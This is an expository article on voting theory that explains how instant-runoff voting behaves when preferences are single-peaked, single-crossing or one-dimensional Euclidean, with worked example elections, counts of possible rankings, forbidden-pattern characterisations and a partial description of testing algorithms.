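# Single-peaked, single-crossing and one-dimensional Euclidean preferences, and how instant-runoff voting behaves under them

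## What is instant-runoff voting, and what would count as erratic?

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects one person from several candidates. Voters rank the candidates, and the count removes the weakest one at a time until one remains. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, traces the idea to Carl George Andrae in Denmark (1855) and Thomas Hare in England (1857), who arrived at it independently. Australia elects its House of Representatives this way. Maine has used the method for federal elections since 2018, New York City for primaries since 2021, and Alaska since 2022. IRV is also called ranked-choice voting, the alternative vote, the Hare rule and, in some technical papers, single transferable vote.

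Some voting theory is about elections in which opinion lies along one line, such as a political spectrum from left to right. Single-peaked, single-crossing and one-dimensional Euclidean preferences are three different ways to make that idea exact. Each condition rules out many possible rankings and guarantees, ties aside, a candidate who would beat every other in a two-way vote. IRV can produce strange results when voters may rank the candidates in any order, and the question is whether any of the three conditions prevents those results.

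### The count

Each voter's ballot is a ranking of the candidates, and the collection of ballots is called a profile. A candidate ranked first on more than half the ballots wins. Otherwise, the candidate with the fewest first places is eliminated, and each of that candidate's ballots transfers to the next remaining candidate on it. The count then repeats with the remaining candidates. In some descriptions, the count stops when a candidate reaches a majority, and in others it continues until one candidate is left. The winner is the same either way, because a candidate with more than half the ballots can never be in last place.

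Many voters rank only some of the candidates, by choice or because the ballot has room for only a few names. Once every candidate ranked on such a ballot has been eliminated, the ballot is "exhausted" and no longer counts, so the winner needs a majority of only the remaining ballots. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 American elections in which nobody had a first-round majority. In 95 of them, the winner finished without a majority of all the ballots cast.

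Versions of IRV differ in how they handle ties for last place. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, all the tied candidates drop out together; other authors break the tie by lot or by alphabetical order. The tie-breaking rule seldom matters with thousands of voters, but it can decide the result in an example with a dozen.

McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, illustrate the count with a small election. Nineteen voters rank three candidates, with no restriction on the rankings they may choose:

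| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 8 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A has 6 first places, B has 8 and C has 5. No candidate has the 10 needed for a majority, so C, who has the fewest, is eliminated. Four of C's ballots pass to A and one passes to B, and A wins the second round by 10 votes to 9.

The usual way to judge such a result is by head-to-head contests, which compare two candidates by counting how many voters rank each above the other. A candidate who wins all of these contests is the Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French theorist the Marquis de Condorcet. A candidate who loses all of them is the Condorcet loser. The nineteen voters produce neither, because their majorities form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. A beats B by 10 to 9, B beats C by 14 to 5, and C beats A by 13 to 6.

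With three candidates, the second round is a head-to-head contest between the two survivors, so in a circle like this the winner depends on who goes out first. C went out, so A faced B and won. C would have won if B had gone out first, and B would have won if A had. A avoided going out first by a single vote. Only the top surviving name on each ballot affects who drops out, so a small shift in votes among the trailing candidates can change who is eliminated and where a large number of ballots go in the next round. Most of the odd behaviour that voting theorists have found in IRV arises this way.

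### Six kinds of erratic outcome

Felsenthal separates "simple" paradoxes, which are visible in one set of ballots, from "conditional" ones, which appear only when one thing about the election changes and the rest stays fixed. Passing over a Condorcet winner and electing a disliked candidate are simple paradoxes. Spoilers, dependence on ballot length, monotonicity failures and the no-show paradox are conditional, so each involves comparing two counts.

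IRV passes over a Condorcet winner when one exists but someone else is elected. The nineteen-voter election has no Condorcet winner, but the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House had one. Two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, ran against a Democrat, Mary Peltola. Begich had the fewest first places, about 53,800 to Palin's 59,000 and Peltola's 75,800, so IRV eliminated him. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. But in Graham-Squire and McCune's tabulation of the ballots, Begich beats Palin head-to-head by roughly 101,000 to 64,000 and Peltola by roughly 88,000 to 79,000.

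A disliked candidate is harder to define. The strictest definition is the Condorcet loser, and IRV never elects one if there are no ties, because the last round is a head-to-head contest that the Condorcet loser would lose. IRV can, however, elect a candidate who is disliked under milder definitions. One is the candidate ranked last by the most voters. Another is the candidate with the lowest Borda score, where a candidate gets one point for each rival ranked below them on each ballot. In the nineteen-voter election, A wins despite doing worst on both measures. Nine voters rank A last, against six for C and four for B, and the Borda scores are 16 for A, 18 for C and 23 for B.

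A spoiler is a losing candidate whose presence changes who wins. *Split Cycle* (2020) rejects a definition that would also count a newcomer who enters the race and wins it. In the nineteen-voter election the spoiler is B, the candidate with the most first places. Without B, C beats A by 13 to 6. IRV protects against one sort of spoiler, the "clone", a candidate whom every voter ranks right next to a similar one, but *Split Cycle* includes an IRV election with a spoiler of another sort. Graham-Squire and McCune use a wider definition, under which a group of losing candidates can together act as a spoiler. Under that definition, every election in which IRV does not elect an existing Condorcet winner has a spoiler effect, because the Condorcet winner would win if everyone except the two winners were removed.

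Ballot length is the largest number of candidates that a ballot lets a voter rank. In *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2022) hold the voters' preferences fixed, cut each ranking to the top names that fit on the ballot, and find the winner at each length. A candidate who wins at one or more lengths is a truncation winner. At length one, IRV is the same as plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first places wins, so B would win the nineteen-voter election with 8. A wins at length two, and also at length three, because a voter's last choice could count only after the other two candidates were eliminated, when the winner is already decided.

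A monotonicity failure occurs when a winner would have lost if some voters had ranked that candidate higher and changed nothing else. The votes in Alaska made one possible. Suppose, as Graham-Squire and McCune do, that 6,000 people who voted for Palin alone had put Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would then have been eliminated before Begich, most of the remaining Palin ballots that named a second choice would have passed to Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. In a second kind of failure, a loser would have won if some voters had ranked that candidate lower. The nineteen-voter election can produce a failure of the first kind only through a tie. If three of the voters who rank B, C, A move A to the top, B and C tie with 5 first places each. If the tie-break then removes B, C beats A by 10 to 9.

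The no-show paradox occurs when a group of voters gets a winner they prefer by not voting. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) allows members of the group to have different rankings, as long as they all prefer the new winner to the old one. In the nineteen-voter election, four of the eight voters who rank B, C, A can cause the paradox. If they stay at home, B has only 4 first places and drops out, the other four B ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 9 to 6. The absent voters get their second choice instead of their last. The same happens if five or six of them stay at home, but if all eight do, A wins again, by 6 to 5.

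### Impossible, or only rarer?

These examples come from elections in which voters could submit any ranking they liked. Tomlinson and colleagues found that IRV can behave "very erratically" across ballot lengths in that setting. They raise the hope that "imposing restrictions on the space of profiles makes IRV more well-behaved", and they test the three classic conditions. The hope is reasonable. In a left-to-right order, a candidate between two others should be nobody's last choice, but A, B and C are each ranked last on some of the nineteen ballots, so no order fits. Any of the three conditions would rule out the circle of majorities. If three candidates include a Condorcet winner, that candidate wins after two of the three possible first removals, whereas in the circle each removal led to a different winner.

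"More well-behaved" can mean two things. The first is that an erratic outcome becomes impossible. Showing this takes a proof, which then holds for every electorate that meets the condition, and one counterexample is enough to refute the claim. For example, McCune and Wilson show that with three candidates and complete, single-peaked ballots, IRV cannot elect the candidate with the most last places. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that single-peaked or single-crossing ballots rule out the most extreme dependence on ballot length, but not all such dependence.

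It can also mean that the outcome becomes rarer, and a proof that the outcome remains possible does very little to settle this. How often it occurs depends on assumptions about how voters and candidates are spread out, how many candidates run and how many voters leave their ballots incomplete. McCune and Wilson put the chance that IRV elects a given type of weak candidate at 5% or less in most of their models, with larger figures only for extremely polarised electorates. Comparing unrestricted ballots with voters on a line needs some care, because moving to the line changes both which rankings can occur and how common the remaining ones are. The second change may affect the frequency as much as the first.

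Most kinds of erratic outcome already seem rare in practice, so they would have little room to become rarer. Among their 182 elections, Graham-Squire and McCune found that IRV passed over a Condorcet winner in 1.1%, had a spoiler in 1.6% and was open to a monotonicity failure of the Alaskan kind in 1.6%. They also found one no-show paradox. Their search could have missed some cases, but they left out elections with a first-round majority, which pushes the rates up. By contrast, Tomlinson and colleagues found that shortening the ballot could change the winner in a quarter of 168 real elections.

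Restricting preferences can also make a paradox more common. Earlier work had found the no-show paradox to be rare under various assumptions, but Mohsin finds IRV highly vulnerable to it when preferences are one-dimensional, and more so as the number of candidates grows. Under the same conditions, voting methods that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one are immune.

Researchers disagree about whether "rarer" is good enough. Felsenthal holds that a few defects, including monotonicity failure, disqualify a voting method however improbable they are, but that the no-show paradox and the failure to elect a Condorcet winner should be judged partly by how likely they are. Graham-Squire and McCune consider all of these outcomes of little practical concern at the rates they observed, and find it hard to believe that voters would try to engineer a monotonicity failure or a no-show paradox.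 They concede that one failure can have large consequences, as in Burlington, Vermont, which repealed IRV after the Condorcet winner lost its 2009 mayoral election. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) answers that nobody has to engineer anything, since endorsements, debates, negative advertisements and scandals move votes in the same ways during any campaign. That seems right, but it explains how a failure could happen without showing that failures are common.

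Felsenthal considers a paradox more tolerable if a method can display it only when the majorities run in a circle than if it can occur in an election with a Condorcet winner. In a circle, every possible winner loses to some other candidate, which partly excuses an odd result. That excuse is unavailable under the three conditions because they rule out such circles.

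## Which ballots do the three conditions allow?

The three conditions are different ways to define what it means for opinion to lie along one line. Single-peaked preferences require an order of the candidates, single-crossing preferences require an order of the voters, and one-dimensional Euclidean (1-Euclidean) preferences require a position on the same line for every candidate and every voter. The standard definitions all assume that each voter ranks every candidate, without ties. A row of letters stands for a ranking, so b a c d means b first and d last.

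### Single-peaked preferences

The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948 for groups that have to agree on a quantity such as a tax rate or a price. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if this politician's second choice were 70% and the third 40%. A graph of how much the politician likes each rate should peak at 20% and fall on both sides. Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, defines a single-peaked curve as one whose slope changes sign at most once, from positive to negative.

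In an election, the candidates replace the tax rates, and their left-to-right order is called the axis. A ranking is single-peaked on an axis if the voter ranks candidate x above candidate y whenever x lies between the voter's favourite and y. A profile is single-peaked if all its ballots are single-peaked on the same axis.

The requirement lets a voter rank two candidates on opposite sides of the favourite in either order. On the axis a b c d, a voter whose favourite is b must rank c above d, but may rank candidate a second, third or last. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (Calver, Pallan and colleagues, 2026) points out that voters have to agree on the order of the candidates but can differ about the distances between them.

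The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed the condition in his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Its main theorem is that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable requirements for every possible profile. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019), in *Arrow on domain conditions*, describe how Arrow then used Black's condition to avoid this impossibility. Arrow stressed that single-peaked voters judge the alternatives' positions similarly even when they disagree about which is best. Elkind and colleagues credit Arrow with finding the condition independently.

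Arrow instead required that, of any three candidates, no voter ranks the middle one below both of the others. Such a ranking would put a valley in the voter's curve. This condition is equivalent to Black's. Suppose a voter ranks b below both a and c, where a is to the left of b and c is to the right. The voter's favourite is therefore to the left or right of b. If it is to the left, b lies between the favourite and c, so Black's definition requires the voter to rank b above c, which contradicts the assumption. If it is to the right, the same argument applies with a in place of c. Conversely, any ranking that breaks Black's rule has a valley, because it puts some candidate below both the favourite and a candidate further out on the same side.

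There is a third equivalent wording, which is the most useful one for following an IRV count. The top two names on a single-peaked ballot, the top three, and so on down the ballot, always form an unbroken stretch of the axis. A voter who starts with b must continue with a or c, since going straight to d would skip c. This makes it easy to list every single-peaked ranking on the axis a b c d:

| Favourite | Single-peaked rankings |
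|---|---|
| a | a b c d |
| b | b a c d, b c a d, b c d a |
| c | c b a d, c b d a, c d b a |
| d | d c b a |

These are 8 of the 24 possible rankings of four candidates. Twelve of the other 16 are ruled out because they put b or c last, and only a candidate at an end of the axis can be ranked last. The remaining four, a c b d, c a b d, b d c a and d b c a, put an end candidate last, but of their top three candidates, they rank the one in the middle on the axis third.

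### Single-crossing preferences

Single-crossing preferences came out of the economics of taxation. *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing* (Saporiti, 2009) gives the example of a vote on an income tax that pays for redistribution. If a moderately rich voter prefers the higher of two tax rates, a poorer voter should too, because poorer voters gain more from redistribution. So when the voters are ordered by income, the supporters of the higher rate are all at the poorer end. The dividing point can differ between pairs of rates, but the order of the voters stays the same.

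A profile is single-crossing if the voters can line up so that, for every pair of candidates, the preference between them switches at most once along the line.

Elkind and colleagues trace single-crossing preferences to work on income taxation by James Mirrlees in 1971, Kevin Roberts in 1977 and Paul Rothstein in 1990. Rothstein called his version "order restriction", and other economists used other names for closely related conditions. In *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, Gans and Smart (1996) showed that each of several such conditions either implies or is equivalent to a general single-crossing condition that uses only voters' rankings, not the strength of their preferences.

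Single-crossing does not restrict the shape of any individual ranking. A voter may like a high tax rate best, a low one next and a medium one least, as long as all the voters' rankings together are single-crossing. Saporiti says this is why the condition can hold in some votes on taxation where preferences are not single-peaked.

Nobody can tell whether a profile is single-crossing by checking one ballot at a time. Any two ballots form a single-crossing profile, because with only two voters no preference can switch more than once. Three ballots can fail, as a b c, b c a and c a b do. Only the second voter ranks b above a, so this voter must stand at one end of the line. The third voter must also stand at an end, because only that voter ranks c above b, and so must the first, because only that voter ranks a above c. The three ballots therefore cannot form a single-crossing profile, since a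 line has only two ends.

Single-peakedness, by contrast, can be checked one ballot at a time once the axis is fixed. With the axis a b c d, each voter can submit any of the eight allowed rankings, whatever the other voters submit.

If the axis is not known in advance, single-peakedness also depends on the whole profile, since every ballot must fit the same axis. One ranking of m candidates is single-peaked on 2<sup>m−1</sup> different axes, but two exactly opposite rankings both fit only one axis and its mirror image. That axis lists the candidates in the same order as one of the two rankings.

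Fixing the order of the candidates does not make single-crossing a ballot-by-ballot condition. Saporiti shows this with three candidates. Suppose their order is a b c, and that voters further to the right on the voters' line lean towards the right-hand candidate in every pair. Two different sets of rankings are then possible:

- a b c, a c b, c a b, c b a
- a b c, b a c, b c a, c b a

Each set is single-crossing in the order shown, and adding any other ranking to either would break this. Together the two sets contain all six rankings of three candidates, so no ranking is ruled out on its own. But an election with this order cannot contain both a c b and b a c. The voter with b a c would have to be to the right of the other voter because she prefers b to a, and to the left because she prefers b to c. To study what happens when voters change their ballots, Saporiti therefore picks one such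 set in advance and lets every voter choose from it.

### 1-Euclidean preferences

The 1-Euclidean condition comes from psychology, where Clyde Coombs developed it in 1950 and in a 1964 book as a way to recover a hidden scale from people's rankings. If you fold a line at the point where a person stands, the items marked on it come out in order of their distance from that person, which is the person's ranking. Coombs used the word "unfolding" for the reverse process of starting with many people's rankings and looking for one line that produces them all.

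A profile is 1-Euclidean if all voters and candidates can be placed on a line so that every voter ranks closer candidates higher. If x(i) is the position of voter i and x(a) is the position of candidate a, then voter i ranks a above b exactly when |x(i) − x(a)| < |x(i) − x(b)|.

The Euclidean condition is restrictive because it allows only one dimension. Elkind and colleagues note that with m − 1 dimensions, any profile of m candidates can be represented by voters who rank candidates by distance. For example, a plane is enough for the three ballots a b c, b c a and c a b, even though majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

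On a line, the comparison between two candidates depends only on which side of their midpoint the voter stands. Suppose a, b, c and d stand at 0, 1, 3 and 7. The six pairs have their midpoints at 0.5, 1.5, 2, 3.5, 4 and 5. A voter who starts far to the left has the ranking a b c d. As the voter moves right, the ranking changes only at these midpoints, and each change swaps two candidates:

| Voter's position | Ranking | Pair that has just swapped |
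|---|---|---|
| Left of 0.5 | a b c d | |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | b a c d | a and b |
| 1.5 to 2 | b c a d | a and c |
| 2 to 3.5 | c b a d | b and c |
| 3.5 to 4 | c b d a | a and d |
| 4 to 5 | c d b a | b and d |
| Right of 5 | d c b a | c and d |

This gives every single-peaked ranking except b c d a, so seven of the eight. A voter with that ranking would have to be left of 2 to prefer b to c and right of 3.5 to prefer d to a.

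Other positions allow b c d a, but then no voter can rank c b a d. For example, if the candidates stand at 0, 4, 6 and 7, the midpoint of a and d is at 3.5 and the midpoint of b and c is at 5, so a voter at 4 ranks b c d a. For any four candidates standing in the order a b c d, only these two midpoints can change places, so the candidates' positions determine which of the two rankings is possible. If the midpoints coincide, neither ranking is possible and only six rankings are left.

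Every 1-Euclidean profile is single-crossing and single-peaked. It is single-crossing because, for each pair of candidates, voters to the left of the midpoint between them prefer the left-hand candidate and voters to the right prefer the other. It is single-peaked because a voter's top k candidates, for any k, are the k nearest, so they are consecutive on the axis.

The definition above excludes voters who stand exactly halfway between two candidates, since they have no strict preference between the two. Tomlinson and colleagues use a slightly looser definition, which lets such voters rank the two candidates either way. With candidates a, b, c and d at 0, 1, 2 and 3, voters at 1.5 could then cast both b c d a and c b a d, and all eight single-peaked rankings could appear in one profile, which would not be single-crossing. The counts that follow assume that no voter stands at a midpoint.

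### How many rankings are possible

Without any restriction, a voter can rank m candidates in m! ways, because there are m choices for first place, m − 1 for second, and so on.

A fixed axis with m candidates allows 2<sup>m−1</sup> single-peaked rankings. The easiest way to count them is to fill in a ballot from the bottom. Last place must go to a candidate at one of the two ends of the axis, and next-to-last place to a candidate at one of the two ends of what remains. This continues until one candidate is left to take first place, so there are two choices for each of the other m − 1 places.

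The number of these rankings a voter can choose from depends on where their favourite is on the axis. Supporters of a candidate at either end must cast the same ballot, while supporters of a candidate in the middle have many options because they can combine the candidates to the left and right in different ways. The table of five-candidate rankings in Calver and colleagues lists 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 rankings for the favourites from left to right. With ten candidates, there is one ranking for each end candidate and 126 for each of the two in the middle.

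A single-crossing profile with m candidates can contain at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 different rankings. When the voters are in single-crossing order, at least one pair of candidates switches order each time the ballot changes from one voter to the next, and no pair switches more than once. There are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so the ballot can change at most m(m−1)/2 times.

The same maximum applies to 1-Euclidean profiles, where two candidates switch order at the midpoint between them. Any number of candidates can reach it if they are placed at 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, with each position twice the previous one plus 1, because no two midpoints then coincide. With even spacing, many midpoints coincide and only 2m − 2 rankings are possible.

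| Candidates | All rankings | Single-peaked on one axis | Most in a single-crossing or 1-Euclidean profile | 1-Euclidean with even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 46 | 18 |

With ten candidates, about one in 7,100 possible rankings is single-peaked on a fixed axis. A single-crossing profile can contain at most 46 different rankings, however many people vote.

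However, we cannot order the conditions by strictness from these counts. For a given axis, the 512 single-peaked rankings are always the same, while different single-crossing profiles can use different sets of up to 46 rankings. Some single-crossing sets are not single-peaked on any axis. One example is Saporiti's set a b c, a c b, c a b, c b a, in which each of the three candidates is someone's last choice.

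### An election with 100 voters

A small election with a left-wing candidate L, a centrist C and a right-wing candidate R meets all three conditions:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | L | C | R | Left of 0.5 |
| 14 | C | L | R | 0.5 to 1 |
| 14 | C | R | L | 1 to 1.5 |
| 34 | R | C | L | Right of 1.5 |

The profile is 1-Euclidean. If L is at 0, C at 1 and R at 2, the midpoints are 0.5 for L and C, 1 for L and R, and 1.5 for C and R. Voters at 0, 0.75, 1.25 and 2 then have the four rankings in the table.

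The other two conditions follow, and are easy to check directly. The profile is single-peaked on the axis L C R because nobody ranks C last. It is single-crossing with the voters in the order of the table because the first 38 voters prefer L to C, the first 52 prefer L to R, and the first 66 prefer C to R. In each case, all later voters have the opposite preference.

These four ballots are the only single-peaked rankings of three candidates on this axis, and all four fit the same candidate positions. Any three-candidate profile of complete, single-peaked ballots is therefore also 1-Euclidean, and hence single-crossing. One such profile can show that none of the three conditions rules out a given outcome, such as IRV passing over a Condorcet winner.

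### What happens when a candidate drops out

IRV removes one candidate in each round, so a condition that held only for the original list of candidates would be of limited use. All three conditions survive the removal of any candidate. Elkind and colleagues call a condition "hereditary" if it survives the removal of candidates and of voters, and the reasons are simple in each case:

- Single-peakedness forbids valleys among any three candidates. Taking a candidate out of the ballots leaves the order of the others unchanged, so it cannot create a new valley.
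- Single-crossing concerns pairs of candidates. Removing a candidate removes some of the pairs and does not affect the rest.
- In a 1-Euclidean profile, everyone else can stay at the same position, and the distances do not change.

Removing a voter also preserves all three conditions. The remaining ballots are still single-peaked on the same axis, the remaining voters are still single-crossing in the same order, and the remaining voters and the candidates can keep their positions on the line.

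Some useful properties of a profile, such as having a Condorcet winner, are not hereditary. Suppose three voters rank x a b c, x b c a and x c a b. All three rank x first, so x is the Condorcet winner. If x withdraws, the majorities among a, b and c form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner. This cannot happen under any of the three conditions, because an election that meets one of them still meets it after a candidate withdraws.

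Single-peakedness also limits where votes can transfer. The top two candidates on a single-peaked ballot are always next to each other on the axis, so when IRV eliminates a candidate, each of that candidate's ballots passes to the nearest remaining candidate on the left or right. This also holds in later rounds, because the ballots are still single-peaked on the shorter axis of remaining candidates. For example, once IRV has eliminated b from the axis a b c d, a and c are neighbours, so a's ballots would pass to c if a were eliminated next.

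So at most two candidates gain votes in any round. When a candidate at the end of the axis is eliminated, all of their votes go to their only neighbour. In the 100-voter election, C would receive all 38 of L's ballots if L were eliminated, or all 34 of R's if R were eliminated. But C has the fewest first places, with 28, so C is eliminated. L and R each receive 14 of C's ballots, and L beats R by 52 to 48.

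Single-peakedness alone does not determine how an eliminated candidate's votes divide between the two neighbours. On the axis a b c d, all of c's supporters could have b as their second choice, or all could have d. In a 1-Euclidean profile, the positions of the voters and candidates determine the split. With a, b, c and d at 0, 1, 3 and 7, c's supporters are the voters between 2 and 5. If c is eliminated first, those between 2 and 4 go to b and those between 4 and 5 go to d, because the midpoint of b and d is 4.

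A single-crossing profile need not have an axis on which it is single-peaked, so "neighbour" may have no clear meaning. Tomlinson and colleagues nevertheless prove that the first candidate whom IRV removes can pass votes to at most two others. Suppose X is removed first and passes votes to three candidates, A, B and C. Take a ballot that begins X A, one that begins X B and one that begins X C, and suppose they come in that order along the line of voters. Then:

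- Everyone before the X A ballot ranks A above B, because the preference between A and B switches later, by the time of the X B ballot.
- Everyone after the X C ballot ranks C above B, because the preference between B and C has already switched.
- Everyone between the X A ballot and the X C ballot ranks X above B, because both of those ballots do.

B therefore has no first places. But X has some, so IRV would have removed B before X, which contradicts the assumption. With complete ballots, the argument also works in later rounds, because the profile of the remaining candidates is still single-crossing.

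The hereditary property covers comparisons in which a candidate withdraws or a group of voters stays home, but not those in which voters change their rankings. If one of the 38 voters with L C R moves R to the top, the new ballot is R L C, which puts C last, so the profile is no longer single-peaked on the axis L C R. No other axis works either, because the remaining ballots include both L C R and its reverse, R C L. A fair test of whether extra support can hurt a candidate under these conditions therefore has to check the changed ballots as well as the original ones.

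## How do the three conditions differ, and how can ballots be tested for them?

The 1-Euclidean condition is the strictest of the three. Every 1-Euclidean profile is also single-peaked and single-crossing, but some profiles are both without being 1-Euclidean. Neither single-peakedness nor single-crossing implies the other.

### How the conditions overlap

A 1-Euclidean profile is single-crossing because voters' preference between any two candidates switches only at the midpoint between them. It is also single-peaked because a voter's nearest candidates are always consecutive on the line.

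Two ballots are enough to show that a single-crossing profile need not be single-peaked:

- d a b c
- d c b a

The two ballots are single-crossing, as any two ballots are. On a single-peaked axis, only the candidates at the ends can come last on a ballot, so a and c would have to be at the ends. The top two candidates on each ballot would also have to be neighbours. The first ballot therefore requires the axis a d b c and the second requires a b d c, so no axis fits both. Voters might rank the candidates this way if d were an outsider whom left and right both liked best, for reasons unrelated to the left-right divide.

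Four ballots show that a single-peaked profile need not be single-crossing:

1. a b c d
2. b c d a
3. c b a d
4. d c b a

All four rankings are single-peaked on the axis a b c d. Voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 3 and 4 prefer c to b, so the first two voters in a single-crossing order would have to be 1 and 2, or 3 and 4. But voters 1 and 3 prefer a to d, while voters 2 and 4 prefer d to a, so the first two would also have to be 1 and 3, or 2 and 4. No order meets both requirements. The conflict comes from voters 2 and 3, because voter 2 is to the left of voter 3 in the choice between b and c but to the right in the choice between a and d.

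A single-crossing profile is single-peaked if every candidate is somebody's first choice. The axis is the ranking of the first voter in line. To see why, suppose this voter ranks a above b above c, but some later voter ranks b below both a and c. By assumption, some voter ranks b first. That voter must come between these two, because the preference between b and c can switch only once. But then the preference between a and b switches twice, from a to b and back to a, which single-crossing forbids.

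Elkind, Faliszewski and Skowron (2014), in *A Characterization of the Single-Peaked Single-Crossing Domain*, use this fact to show that a profile meets both conditions exactly when one can add voters to get a single-crossing profile in which every candidate is some voter's first choice.

The same fact applies to IRV, which first eliminates candidates with no first-place votes. Removing them transfers no votes and leaves only candidates with at least one first-place vote. So if complete ballots are single-crossing, the election is also single-peaked by the time any vote transfers, even if it was not at the start.

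### Profiles that meet both conditions but do not fit on a line

Elkind, Faliszewski and Skowron also construct a profile of 6 voters and 17 candidates that is single-peaked and single-crossing but not 1-Euclidean. Coombs had given an example with 16 voters and 6 candidates in his 1964 book. Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger (2015), in *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain*, found a much smaller one, with only three voters:

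| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | c b a d e f |
| 2 | c d b e f a |
| 3 | e d c f b a |

The ballots are single-peaked on the axis a b c d e f and single-crossing in the order shown. No other axis fits except the mirror image, so the candidates would have to stand on the line in the order a to f. Each voter then puts a requirement on the distances between them:

- Voter 1 prefers c to b, and so stands to the right of the midpoint of b and c. The same voter prefers a to d, and so stands to the left of the midpoint of a and d. The first midpoint must therefore be to the left of the second, which means x(b) + x(c) < x(a) + x(d). Rearranged, this is x(b) − x(a) < x(d) − x(c), so the gap between a and b is smaller than the gap between c and d.
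- Voter 2 prefers f to a and b to e. By the same reasoning, the gap between e and f is smaller than the gap between a and b.
- Voter 3 prefers e to d and c to f, so the gap between c and d is smaller than the gap between e and f.

Any two of these requirements can hold at once, but all three together imply that the gap between a and b is smaller than itself.

The rankings in the 17-candidate example also require incompatible distances. Five of the candidates, numbered 1 to 5, lie in that order along the line. Three voters' rankings require the gaps between these five to shrink from left to right, so 1 and 3 must be further apart than 3 and 5. Another voter's ranking requires 1 and 3 to be closer together than 3 and 5.

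No example is smaller than the three-voter one. Chen and Grottke (2018), in *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles*, prove that any single-peaked profile with two voters is 1-Euclidean. They also used a computer to generate every profile with up to five candidates that is both single-peaked and single-crossing, and found positions on a line for all of them. With five or fewer candidates, a profile is therefore 1-Euclidean exactly when it meets both conditions, however many people vote. With six candidates and three voters, 48 of the 4,179 profiles that meet both conditions (about 1%) are not 1-Euclidean.

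### Forbidden patterns

A profile that meets any of the three conditions still meets it after voters or candidates are removed. So if a few voters' rankings of a few candidates violate a condition, the whole profile violates it too. A condition can therefore be defined by listing the small patterns that a profile must not contain.

Ballester and Haeringer showed in 2011 that a profile is single-peaked exactly when it avoids two patterns:

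- Three voters each rank a different one of three candidates below the other two.
- One voter ranks a above b above c, another ranks c above b above a, and both rank a fourth candidate, d, above b.

On a single-peaked ballot, the middle candidate of three is never the lowest. In the first pattern, each of the three is lowest on some ballot, so none can be in the middle. In the second pattern, for example the ballots d a b c and d c b a, b must be between a and c because each of them is the lowest of the three on one ballot. If d is on the same side of b as c, the first voter ranks b below candidates on both sides of it, a and d. If d is on the same side as a, the second voter ranks b below c and d, which are also on both sides of it. Either way, one of the ballots is not single-peaked.

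Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger did the same for single-crossing profiles in 2013. They also found two patterns, in which the pairs of candidates may overlap:

- There are three voters and three pairs of candidates, and each voter disagrees with the other two about one of the pairs.
- There are four voters and two pairs of candidates, and the voters hold all four possible combinations of preferences on the two pairs.

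In the first pattern, each of the three voters would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. The second pattern is the reason the four-ballot example was not single-crossing, with b and c as one pair and a and d as the other. That example also contains the first pattern. Among voters 1, 2 and 3, only voter 1 prefers a to b, only voter 2 prefers d to a, and only voter 3 prefers c to b, so the first three ballots are enough to rule out single-crossing.

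Pointing to at most three voters and four candidates is enough to prove that a profile is not single-peaked. At most four voters and six candidates are enough to prove that it is not single-crossing. Elkind and colleagues count 5 forbidden patterns for single-peakedness and 30 for single-crossing, treating the patterns as complete ballots and ignoring the names of the voters and candidates.

The 1-Euclidean condition has no such finite list. Chen and colleagues prove this by constructing an infinite series of profiles, with 4 voters and 8 candidates, 6 voters and 12 candidates, and so on. None is 1-Euclidean, but each becomes 1-Euclidean if any one voter is removed. As in the three-voter example, each voter forces one gap to be smaller than the next, until the last voter forces the last gap to be smaller than the first, which is impossible.

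Suppose a finite list existed and its largest pattern had 50 voters. A profile from the series with more than 50 voters is not 1-Euclidean, so it would have to contain one of the listed patterns. At least one voter would not be part of that pattern. Removing that voter would leave the pattern intact but make the profile 1-Euclidean, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any other number.

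### Testing ballots by computer

A simple test using a finite list of patterns is to search every small group of voters and candidates for those patterns. The search is slow because 1,000 voters can form about 41 billion groups of four. Faster tests try to build the axis, the order of voters or the positions directly.

**Single-peaked.** The computer builds the axis from the ends inwards, using the candidates ranked last. For the three-voter profile above, it works like this:

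1. Candidate f is last on one ballot and a on the other two, so they go at the ends. It does not matter which is on the left.
2. Among b, c, d and e, voters 1 and 2 rank e last and voter 3 ranks b last, so b and e go next. Voter 3 ranks b above a but below f, so b must go beside a. Voter 1 ranks e above f but below a, so e must go beside f. The axis is now a b _ _ e f.
3. Candidates c and d remain. Voter 3 ranks c above b but below e, so c goes beside b, which leaves d beside e.

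The rule in steps 2 and 3 prevents valleys. If b were beside f, voter 3 would rank b below both f on one side and the favourite, e, on the other. The rule applies only when the voter prefers some other unplaced candidate to the one being placed. If no ballot determines the side, the candidate can go on either one. If only one candidate is ranked last at the start, that candidate can go at either end.

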